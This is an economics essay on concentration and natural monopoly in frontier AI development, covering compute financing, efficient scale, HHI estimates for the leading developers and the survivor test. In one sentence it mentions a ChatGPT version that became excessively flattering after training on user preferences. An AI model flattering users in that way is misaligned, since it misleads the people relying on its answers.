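Contracts can divide the risk among several companies. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for five years from a company that exists only for this purpose. According to Epoch AI, that company arranged to borrow $34.5 billion to buy the chips and will repay its lenders from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, must either take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a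 reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion don't have this protection.

Most of the protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest and the unprotected debt pays 8.5 per cent, which gives some idea of how lenders see the risk. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Separate companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build the five data centres, and Fluidstack will rent the space and supply it to Anthropic. The lease at one site, Lake Mariner, runs for ten years, with options to extend by another ten. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay.

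Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced this programme in November 2025, yet lenders have since put up nearly $50 billion for it. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This weakens the claim that only a few companies can raise the money needed, at least for developers that already have sales. A newcomer with no revenue would have less to offer lenders and might not find a company like Broadcom or Google willing to back its payments.

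Long contracts may also affect how established developers respond to competition. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them can serve another customer on idle chips at little extra cost. It can therefore deter rivals by charging low prices.

### Efficient scale with AI figures

At a margin of 10 per cent, a developer reaches minimum efficient scale (MES) when it spends ten times its fixed cost on serving customers. That is $5 billion if the fixed cost is the $0.5 billion that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, or $50 billion if the fixed cost is the full $5 billion of research compute.

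The formula uses the cost of serving customers, which for Anthropic was far below revenue. Serving cost less than $3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion on an annual basis, more than both required amounts, but if serving still took less than a third of the compute bill that quarter, it cost at most about $13 billion a year. That upper limit is more than twice the lower requirement and about a quarter of the higher one.

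The higher requirement has also risen since 2024. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, more than half of it on research, so its research compute cost about $9 billion a year or more. A developer with that fixed cost would need to spend $90 billion a year on serving.

The next table uses Epoch AI's figures to make the same comparison for three developers in 2025. The last column shows ten times the research compute.

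| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving compute needed for MES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $41 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $1.4 billion |
| Z.ai, January to June | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $1.8 billion |

All three were far below MES by this measure. To reach it, Anthropic would have had to serve customers at 15 times its actual scale, and Z.ai at about 200 times.

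The comparison probably overstates the shortfall for a fast-growing company, because much of this year's research goes into models that it will sell next year to a larger market. Comparing Anthropic's research compute for 2025 with its serving costs for 2026 would narrow the gap, though not close it. But the table leaves out the cost of research staff, which is also largely fixed and made up at least 29 per cent of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined.

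The relevant fixed cost depends on the developer's goal. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research, so the larger figure applies. A follower that can learn from others which methods work may need to pay for little more than a final training run.

The choice strongly affects how much size matters. Suppose one developer spends $10 billion on serving customers and a smaller rival spends $5 billion, with the same cost per reply. If each has a fixed cost of $0.5 billion, the smaller developer's average cost is about 5 per cent higher, which it might make up for with a slightly better product. If each has a fixed cost of $5 billion, the smaller developer's average cost is 33 per cent higher.

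The fixed cost of developing a model also changes how many developers the market has room for. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter rate together come to about $90 billion a year. Even if all of that went on serving customers, it would support only one developer of efficient size at a fixed cost of $5 billion, compared with 18 at $0.5 billion.

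## How concentrated frontier development is, and what the survivor test shows

The formula for minimum efficient scale (MES) gives the largest number of developers that could all operate at the lowest cost. How many actually compete depends on which part of the industry one counts. Designing chips, owning them and using them to develop models are separate businesses, and few companies are in all three.

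The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger would harm competition if it would raise the index by more than 100 and leave it above that threshold. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500.

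### Chips and their owners

Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the number of low-precision operations per second that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up over 13 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google's TPU chips made up nearly 4 million.

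That gives Nvidia about 65 per cent of the total and Google about 19 per cent. The squares of those two shares alone add up to almost 4,600, so chip design is highly concentrated by either set of guidelines. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

Ownership of AI compute is more evenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 25 per cent and Meta roughly 10 per cent, which leaves about 36 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. None of those three owned more than Google, so however they divided the 36 per cent, the index for ownership must be between about 1,150 and 1,500. That is below the 1,800 line, even though five companies own most of the compute.

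Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, a share that had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figure omits smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, a large number for one developer but small compared with 20 million.

### Who uses the compute

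Chip ownership is a poor guide to chip use. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they run on. Google owns more than anyone, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares that hardware with Google's advertising and search systems and with outside customers, including Anthropic.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to five developers, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The last two columns give each developer's share of the five-company total.

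| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90 per cent range, December 2025 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | 26% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | 29% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | 14% | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | 17% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203 | 635 | 587 to 787 | 14% | 10% |

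The quality of the evidence varies widely. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that would run. SpaceX's filings give fairly exact chip counts for SpaceXAI, although Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure, 615,000, when it launched the dataset. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips, and Epoch AI describes its estimate of Meta's split as rough. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed.

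### Five firms or the whole world

If these five developers are the whole market, the index for December 2025 is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.2² + 10.3² ≈ 2,200

This is above the 2023 threshold for a highly concentrated market and below the 2010 one. Uncertainty in the estimates for individual developers hardly affects that result. Putting Google DeepMind at the top of its range raises the index to about 2,440, and the index cannot fall below 2,000, the score for five equal firms. Any market defined as these five companies is therefore highly concentrated by the 2023 standard, whatever their individual shares.

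The result is very different if the market is all AI compute. Epoch AI thinks the five probably used less than half of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. Halving every share divides the sum of squares by four, so the five contribute at most about 550. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 16 million H100-equivalents were running then, which would put the five at 38 per cent of the total and their contribution at about 330. Other users would add to this, but they are numerous and varied, including smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

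A merger's effect on the index depends heavily on whether shares are of the five firms' compute or of all operating compute. When two firms combine, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Anthropic bought SpaceXAI, the five-firm index would rise by 2 × 19.4 × 10.3, or about 400, and the agencies would presume harm. The two firms have 7.4 and 4.0 per cent of all operating compute, so an index based on those shares would rise by only 59.

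Antitrust agencies choose between such definitions by asking what customers could buy instead. They look for a group of products whose prices a single seller could profitably raise by a small amount, typically 5 per cent. By this test, all AI compute is too broad a market for frontier models. A company that wants an AI system to write software can't switch to the chips that recommend videos on Instagram. Those chips still matter for entry, because Meta could move some of them to its AI laboratory if the profits were high enough.

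Five developers may be too narrow a market, however. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the dataset began with the largest American developers partly because Epoch AI knows that industry best. In principle, the dataset would also cover developers with less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese ones. Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents. If ten Chinese developers split these equally, adding them to the market would lower the index from 2,200 to about 1,650, below the line. That overstates the effect, because Chinese companies use many of these chips for other things. But the Chinese developers' models could take more sales from the American developers than their small share of compute suggests.

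Shares of sales would be a better measure, but it isn't always clear whose sales they are. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that these sales brought in about $1 billion in 2025, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic counts all that revenue as its own and pays for the compute. Under the arrangement it had with Microsoft until 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of the equivalent revenue and didn't pay for the compute. The same kind of sale would therefore add five times as much to Anthropic's market share as to OpenAI's.

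Compute is also a poor guide to who sells the most. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic first among suppliers of AI to businesses, ahead of OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI agrees with that order, though not necessarily with Menlo's estimates of market share, and estimates that Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic at the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in models that carry out programming tasks on their own. A customer who needs the best model for that work may have two suppliers to choose from, but has many more if it can accept a model a few months behind the frontier.

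The broad market may become concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year while the world total tripled. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI starts the pair at 20 per cent and assumes that both keep growing at OpenAI's rate, which doubles their share in two and a half years. If they were the same size, each would have 30 per cent in a little under four years, enough to put the index for all AI compute at 1,800 before counting any other company. They couldn't keep up this pace for long, because their growth would soon depend on how fast the world can produce chips.

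### Stigler's test

An index measures how concentrated an industry is but doesn't explain why. Stigler's survivor test is an attempt to infer the reason by looking at which sizes of firm gain market share. *Diseconomies of Scale*, a paper from the consultancy Tellusant, quotes Stigler's claim that "the competition between different sizes of firms sifts out the more efficient enterprises".

To apply the test, an economist sorts the firms in an industry into size classes at two or more dates and calculates each class's share. Classes that gain or hold their share are efficient, and MES is the smallest efficient size. The economist needs no information about costs, which companies rarely publish and accountants measure in different ways.

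Stigler's main example was steel. He sorted American steelmakers by their share of national capacity:

| Company's share of national capacity | Combined share of companies this size, 1930 | Combined share, 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 per cent | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| 2.5 to 25 per cent | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Above 25 per cent | 38.7% | 34.5% |

The small companies and the largest one, US Steel, lost share. Stigler concluded that companies with between 2.5 and 25 per cent of the industry were about equally efficient. The lower end of that range is close to Bain's figure of just under 2 per cent for an efficient steel plant.

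Later evidence on steel also supports the survivor test. Robert Rogers, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, applied it to large integrated steel mills. His result was consistent with an engineering estimate that a mill needed to make 6 million tons a year to reach the lowest cost.

The test is less reliable when a size class has very few members, because a single firm crossing a boundary can make the whole class look efficient or inefficient. In Stigler's original table, which divided the middle range more finely, the combined share of companies with 5 to 10 per cent of capacity rose from 11 per cent in 1930 to 14 per cent in 1938, then fell to 8 per cent in 1951. The class had two companies in 1930 and one in 1951.

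### Applying it to developers

Treated as one size class, the five largest developers gained share in 2025. Their combined compute grew 4.2-fold, from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. Their share of all the AI chips ever sold rose from about 22 to 31 per cent. OpenAI had only 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. The hyperscalers, the largest owners, also gained share, rising from 63 to 71 per cent.

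Stigler would conclude that very large developers are not too large to be efficient. But the test can't show how small an efficient developer could be, because the other 69 per cent of chips don't belong to a class of small developers and are mostly used for other work. A small developer could have doubled its share of the market for AI models in 2025 even as the share of chips held by "everyone else" fell.

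There is no sign that size helped among the five either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two largest in 2024, had 55 per cent of the group's compute that year and 54 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and xAI started 2025 with almost exactly the same amount, about 200,000 H100-equivalents each, so their starting size can't explain why Anthropic's compute then grew nearly sixfold and xAI's threefold.

Even Anthropic's gain is uncertain, because Epoch AI used different kinds of evidence for the two years. It inferred the 2024 figure from reported spending and the 2025 figure mainly from OpenAI's memo, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. If the same ratio held for their compute at the end of the year, Anthropic's share of the group would have fallen slightly, to 13 per cent. That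 share is probably too low, since one Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic already had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year.

An economist with data on a few hundred factories can test whether a shift between size classes is larger than chance would produce, but five developers are too few for such a test to show much. *Using the Survivor Technique to Estimate Returns to Scale* (Giordano, 2003) distinguishes the survivor test from studies of how individual firms grow, such as those based on Gibrat's law. Under that law, a firm's percentage growth in any period does not depend on its size, so luck alone eventually produces a few very large firms, because some have several good years in a row. The growth of the five developers in 2025 is also compatible with this explanation.

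### Entry, exit and takeover

The entry of new developers is better evidence about barriers than small changes in share. The most striking cases are OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had far more money, chips and researchers than either when they began, and it still owns more AI compute than any other company. Yet Google's leaders saw OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, as a threat to the survival of the search business. Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was probably using about as much compute as Google DeepMind.

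Both newcomers rented their computing power, so the cost of building data centres did not keep them out. They also entered when a frontier training run cost tens of millions of dollars or less, and they had rich backers in Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their success therefore doesn't prove that a newcomer could do the same today.

xAI is a better test because it started later. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, after GPT-4 was already on sale. By September 2024 it was running 100,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, on which it spent $6 billion that year. Two and a half years after its founding it was probably fifth in the world by compute. For a founder who could raise billions of dollars, being late was not an insuperable obstacle. In Bain's terms, this suggests that the capital requirement was a bigger barrier than any lack of room in the market.

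Chinese developers have entered with far fewer resources. In *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (2025), Marty and Warin treat the arrival of DeepSeek in January 2025 as the main challenge to the idea that established companies are secure, but they conclude that efficient training methods reduce the need for compute only marginally and leave the advantages of scale in place. They also report the opposite view, held by Abbott and Marar, that open data, better algorithms and talent can make up for a lack of resources.

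Several smaller developers have left the frontier without going bankrupt. In 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, Amazon did much the same with Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI. None of these was formally an acquisition, so a count of mergers would miss all three. Marty and Warin note that partnerships between large technology companies and new developers have become more common than outright purchases, and can be seen as a means to the same end.

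Takeovers can also leave the number of developers unchanged. SpaceX bought xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI. In 2026 SpaceX also bought Cursor, which makes programming tools, and Cursor's staff now develop models with SpaceXAI. The Cursor purchase removed a company that might have become an independent developer.

SpaceX has since begun renting chips to its competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for another 110,000 chips, and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, took a smaller share for $150 million a month. If Google's chips are recent, as Epoch AI presumes, its price is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Customers who signed long contracts in the summer of 2025 paid around $1.50. At such prices SpaceX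 may earn more by renting its chips to rivals than by using them itself.

These leases make the industry more concentrated without any merger. Moving 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the five-firm index by about 120 points. But SpaceXAI remains in the market, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. Reflection's lease shows that a newcomer can still rent chips from an established developer if it can pay $1.8 billion a year.

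### Other reasons to survive

Critics of the survivor test have long objected that firms can prosper for reasons unrelated to cost. *Optimum Plant Size in United Kingdom Industries* (1973) calls this the main criticism and gives restrictive agreements and control of scarce resources as examples. Stigler accepted part of the objection, acknowledging that monopoly power might make a size profitable. He defined an efficient size as one at which a firm can cope with everything it actually faces, including regulation and labour disputes, so a size that is efficient for the firm may be wasteful for society. The economic historian Jeremy Atack adds that even when the test's assumptions hold, its estimates of the best size are only descriptive.

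The critics' objections apply strongly to AI developers, because the test relies on losses to make inefficient firms shrink, and investors can delay that for years. Anthropic's compute cost more than its revenue in 2025, yet it was among the fastest-growing of the five. Its investors may well be right about its future profits, but until it earns them, its growth is evidence of what they expect. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory depend on their parent companies, which can fund them from advertising revenue for as long as they like.

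Governments also influence which developers grow. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and official Nvidia exports paused after it tightened the rules on the H20 chip. China's falling share of the world's compute is therefore weak evidence that its developers are inefficient. Moonshot, which matched Grok 4 with about one per cent of the compute, doesn't look inefficient. State support can have the opposite effect and keep a high-cost developer in business. Marty and Warin describe growing pressure on governments to pay for national AI capacity to gain independence from foreign suppliers.

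Control of scarce resources is the critics' oldest example and perhaps their most relevant. Google, Amazon and Microsoft decide how much compute to rent to developers that compete with their own. Marty and Warin call such infrastructure "quasi-essential", meaning a rival could operate without it but would offer a noticeably worse service. Large customers can cause shortages too. Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely reason the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. The survivor test would classify a small developer that gave up because of that increase as inefficiently small, even if it had used its chips better than anyone else.

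Compute is also a flawed measure of size because it is an input, whereas Stigler measured steelmakers by how much steel they could make. A developer that wastes half its chips needs twice as many, and that waste would count as growth under the survivor test. Sales would be a better measure, but a developer can also increase sales while losing money.

Stigler also had two decades of data, whereas the comparison of all five developers covers only one year. Each developer at least tripled its compute that year, so the competition that is supposed to eliminate inefficient sizes had barely begun.

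The market's growth may be more informative than the shares within it. Tellusant's paper points out that if every industry had an optimal firm size, the number of firms should rise as the economy grows, but it does not. Frontier AI has followed the same pattern so far. The five developers' compute quadrupled in 2025, and the increase was enough for fifteen more developers of the five's average size a year earlier. No new developer is known to have joined them at that scale. Either something kept newcomers out, or the minimum size for a frontier developer grew about as fast as the market.

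## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The number of large frontier developers stayed the same in 2025 while their combined compute quadrupled. This may be because frontier AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market at lower cost than two or more firms could. If so, a bigger market might not bring in more developers, and governments might do better to regulate the remaining developers than to encourage new entrants.

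### Subadditive cost

A market is a natural monopoly if its costs are subadditive. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce Q units. Costs are subadditive if, for every way of dividing the output between two firms,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

A high fixed cost doesn't by itself make a market a natural monopoly. Suppose a town eats as much bread as two ovens can bake. One baker would spend $10,000 on one $2,000 recipe and two $4,000 ovens. Two bakers would spend $12,000, because each would need a recipe as well as an oven. The saving comes entirely from the recipe. If recipes were free, one baker would have no advantage over two, even though the ovens are the larger expense.

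Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use a ping-pong ball factory to make a similar point. The factory is expensive to build and cheap to run, but once it is at capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory at least as cheaply as the first firm could. They add that airlines and power plants are not natural monopolies, although their high fixed costs make them look like natural monopolies.

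A developer has to pay to train a model only once. If training costs F and each reply costs c, one developer can supply all Q replies the market wants for F + cQ, while two developers that split the customers spend 2F + cQ. The second developer adds F to the total, whether F is a thousand dollars or ten billion. Strictly speaking, then, any AI model or computer game is a natural monopoly as long as it would satisfy every customer.

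It is more useful to ask how much a second developer would add to the total cost, as a proportion:

F/(F + cQ)

If a model costs $1 billion to develop and $100 billion to run for customers, a second developer adds 1 per cent to the total cost, and the benefits of competition could easily be worth that. If running it costs only $1 billion, a second developer adds 50 per cent.

### The case for natural monopoly

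In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early case that some AI applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development costs and network effects are especially large. A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Narechania reasoned that the average computing cost of a query would keep falling as queries increased, because each one costs little once the model exists.

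Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They started from the high fixed cost of training, which they put at over $100 million for GPT-4, and pointed out that most such estimates leave out trial runs. The estimates are also unreliable. In a later draft of the paper, Vipra and Korinek (2024) reported that Google's Gemini had cost about $630 million, three-quarters of it for compute, but by November 2024 they were citing an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Gemini Ultra.

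Vipra and Korinek's next premise is that serving customers is cheap. A single reply costs very little, though they noted that a business might need millions a day, so the total could still be large.

They also argued that AI has economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, and adapting it to each use costs far less than training it. If the basic model costs F and the two adaptations cost f₁ and f₂, a single developer pays F + f₁ + f₂, while two specialists that each train their own model pay 2F + f₁ + f₂ in total.

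The last premise is data feedback. When people use a model, their conversations give the developer material for improving it, and a better model attracts more users. Narechania emphasised that the first application on the market gets this material before any competitor. Vipra and Korinek thought the effect was minor compared with the economies of scale.

From these premises they concluded that a single producer would be most efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. They did not recommend having one, since it would have great market power. They also limited the conclusion to the most capable models and expected intense competition behind the frontier.

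Korinek and Vipra were less confident a year later. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) reported that 16 developers had already surpassed the original GPT-4. They still saw growing pressure towards natural monopoly, because rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market was growing too, and they thought it was unclear whether it would grow faster than training costs.

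### Fixed costs and demand

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, reply that fixed costs are small compared with demand. They illustrate this with rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to serve its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. On these figures, one developer could supply the market for $6 billion and two for $7 billion, about 17 per cent more. Revenue of $10 billion would cover the costs of five developers if competition didn't lower prices.

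The $1 billion is for the training run alone. If we replace it with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, one developer costs $10 billion and two together cost $15 billion. The same revenue then supports only one developer.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that frontier developers lose money and attribute this mostly to heavy investment in research and growth. That may be right, but a developer has to keep making this investment to stay at the frontier.

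More recent figures give their argument more support. Anthropic's research compute cost about 90 per cent of its revenue in 2025, but its spending on all compute was less than 60 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At least one leading developer's sales have therefore been growing faster than its compute costs. Anthropic may have taken some of those sales from other developers, in which case the market as a whole grew more slowly.

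Goldstein and Salib also cite fierce competition and falling prices as evidence against monopoly. An index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026). But a natural monopoly can go through a period of fierce competition before most of the firms fail. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut one another until the price falls to marginal cost and none of them can recover their fixed costs. They noted that many digital platforms had started this way, with years of losses before a shake-out left one or a few dominant companies.

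Anthropic's accounts for 2026 don't fit this pattern. Its third-quarter revenue was probably at least five times what it spent on serving customers. Several strong competitors had not pushed its prices anywhere near marginal cost.

Differences between products may explain this. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users prefer Claude's personality to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at programming while another is better at mathematics. Some customers will pay for both. Narechania concedes a similar point with the example of two music recommendation services that coexist because one bases its suggestions on genre and the other on lyrics. A single developer might serve everyone more cheaply, but customers who want something different will still support a second one.

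The OECD also reports that AI agents use far more tokens (the small units of text models process) per task than chatbots do. This makes each task more expensive to serve, which raises cQ relative to F. A second developer therefore adds a smaller proportion to the total cost.

### User data and reinforcement learning

Data feedback creates a lasting advantage only if additional data keeps improving the model. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a trailing firm can benefit more from new data than the leader if returns diminish quickly enough. Suppose a model improves by the same amount each time its developer doubles the number of conversations it has collected. A newcomer with 1 million conversations would then gain as much from the next million as a leader with 100 million would from the next 100 million.

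Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that user data hardly matters any more. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which requires good problems, virtual environments for the model to work in and reliable ways of checking the answers. They add that too much training on what users like can do harm, citing a version of ChatGPT that became excessively flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) likewise argues that competition authorities have overstated the data advantages of large platforms.

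They allow for exceptions. A model learning to do an electrician's work might have to direct a person at a real site and watch the results by video. But they suggest that the developer might then have to pay that person, so the lesson wouldn't simply be a by-product of having many customers.

Their argument weakens the data-feedback case for natural monopoly but strengthens the case based on high fixed costs. A developer pays to build a training environment once, however many customers it has. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that developers need more compute when they replace human data with simulations or synthetic text, which makes compute a bigger barrier to entry. This shift still helps newcomers in one respect, because they can raise money to buy compute and environments but could not buy a competitor's conversations with its customers.

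Korinek and Vipra identified another kind of feedback, which doesn't depend on customers. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best model can work faster on the next one. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. If this effect is strong enough, and progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage will grow with each model until nobody can catch up.

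The short lag of open-weight models is evidence that this had not happened by the first half of 2026. However, the lag is measured only between released models, and a developer could be further ahead with a model that it uses only internally.

### Why followers catch up

A follower is a developer that reaches a level of capability some months after the frontier developers, usually at lower cost. Goldstein and Salib believe followers will prevent monopoly indefinitely, partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate from researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four. They argue that the first railway company would not have kept its monopoly for long if the cost of laying track had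 fallen like this.

The estimate dates from March 2024, and individual models can differ widely from it. DeepSeek released V3 about 21 months after GPT-4. Halving every eight months would reduce $100 million to about $16 million over that period, but DeepSeek reported a cost of just over $5 million for V3, which was better than GPT-4. The gap is much larger for Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4 with almost 99 per cent less training compute, compared with an expected saving of 43 per cent.

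Steady progress in algorithms can't explain a difference that large. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and the tests may miss some of what the larger model can do. It is therefore risky to infer a general rate of progress from the most impressive current follower.

Goldstein and Salib's other reason is the way performance depends on compute. Performance follows a power law, so doubling it requires several orders of magnitude more training compute. Suppose a model's prediction error is proportional to

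compute^(−0.05)

Halving the error would then take about a million times as much compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12 per cent higher.

This makes it cheap to come close to the frontier in prediction error, but customers pay for what a model can do, and a small difference in error might decide whether it can finish a long programming job. Anthropic's customers pay a lot even though they could download a model only a few months behind, which would be hard to explain if every follower's model were nearly as useful as the best one.

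For everyday requests, older models do hold up fairly well. Korinek and Vipra used scores from LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, the probability that people prefer its answer is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303, which gave OpenAI's a 55 per cent chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. The original GPT-4, by then 20 months old, scored 1,186 and by the same formula would still have beaten the leader 29 per cent of the time. The gap would probably be wider on tasks that only a few models can do.

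### Distillation and its limits

A follower can also save money through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. In 2023 a leaked memo by a Google engineer claimed that small models such as Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had trained on ChatGPT's outputs, could approach the abilities of large ones. But Vipra and Korinek cited later research which found that imitation models gave similar answers to general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. More recent successes with as few as 1,000 examples don't necessarily contradict this finding, because the examples may mainly help a model use knowledge it already has. In that case, the follower still has to pay for good pre-training.

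Distillation also depends on access to the stronger model, so a developer could keep its best model in-house to protect its lead. It would then lose the revenue from selling access.

Distillation reduces the cost to society of having several developers, because followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's research. But if followers take too many of the leader's customers, the leader may not earn enough to pay for that research. Goldstein and Salib think a lead of a few months gives developers enough time to profit, and that the prospect of losing it pushes them to keep innovating. This may be true now, but it would become less plausible if research costs kept rising while the lead shrank from months to weeks.

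### What DeepSeek's five million dollars bought

DeepSeek's figure of just over $5 million for training V3 became the best-known evidence that followers can train models cheaply. Like Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion figure, it excludes research costs. Critics objected that DeepSeek must have spent much more to work out how to train a model so cheaply.

Goldstein and Salib accept this but offer two replies. The first is that OpenAI also had research costs that its published figure left out. This fairly defends comparing the two training runs, but neither figure is the cost of becoming a developer. If final runs took a similar share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a $5 million run would imply $22 million to $52 million of research compute before staff costs, which is still very little by frontier standards.

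Their other reply is that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million, because the research has been done. This argument is stronger, since DeepSeek published a detailed technical report that later developers can learn from. But those developers would still need people who can carry out the training, and they would end up with the equivalent of a late-2024 model that anyone can download for free.

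The argument also depends on developers continuing to publish their methods, which Korinek and Vipra think competition has discouraged since ChatGPT appeared. If the best methods stay secret, each follower will have to repeat more of the research, and the cost of entry will rise further above the cost of a training run.

### Open weights and the cost of competition

Open-weight models change the economics of natural monopoly more than cheap training does. The usual objection to having several suppliers is that each has to pay the fixed cost of training. When a developer publishes its weights, that cost is paid only once, and any number of companies can run the model and compete for customers. A company that adapts the model for hospitals or law firms pays only for the adaptation. Economies of scope remain, but other companies can now benefit from them as well as the original developer.

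Korinek and Vipra explain why giving away model weights is efficient. One person's use of the weights doesn't leave less for anyone else, so the ideal price for a copy is zero. But a developer that charges nothing needs another way to pay for training. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. It had also entered the market late, and Korinek and Vipra think publishing the weights was the only way it could be a relevant competitor. Giving models away would cost more for a developer that depends on selling access to them.

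Open-weight models lag closed models by four months on average, though the lag can differ greatly between tasks. This average roughly limits how long a frontier developer can charge a high price for most of what its model does.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that open-weight models can fully solve market concentration. Developers release models with varying degrees of openness, and companies that run them still need chips and cloud services, which a few large companies dominate. A cloud provider could favour its own models over those of its customers. Dominant technology companies have also used open-source software to strengthen their position.

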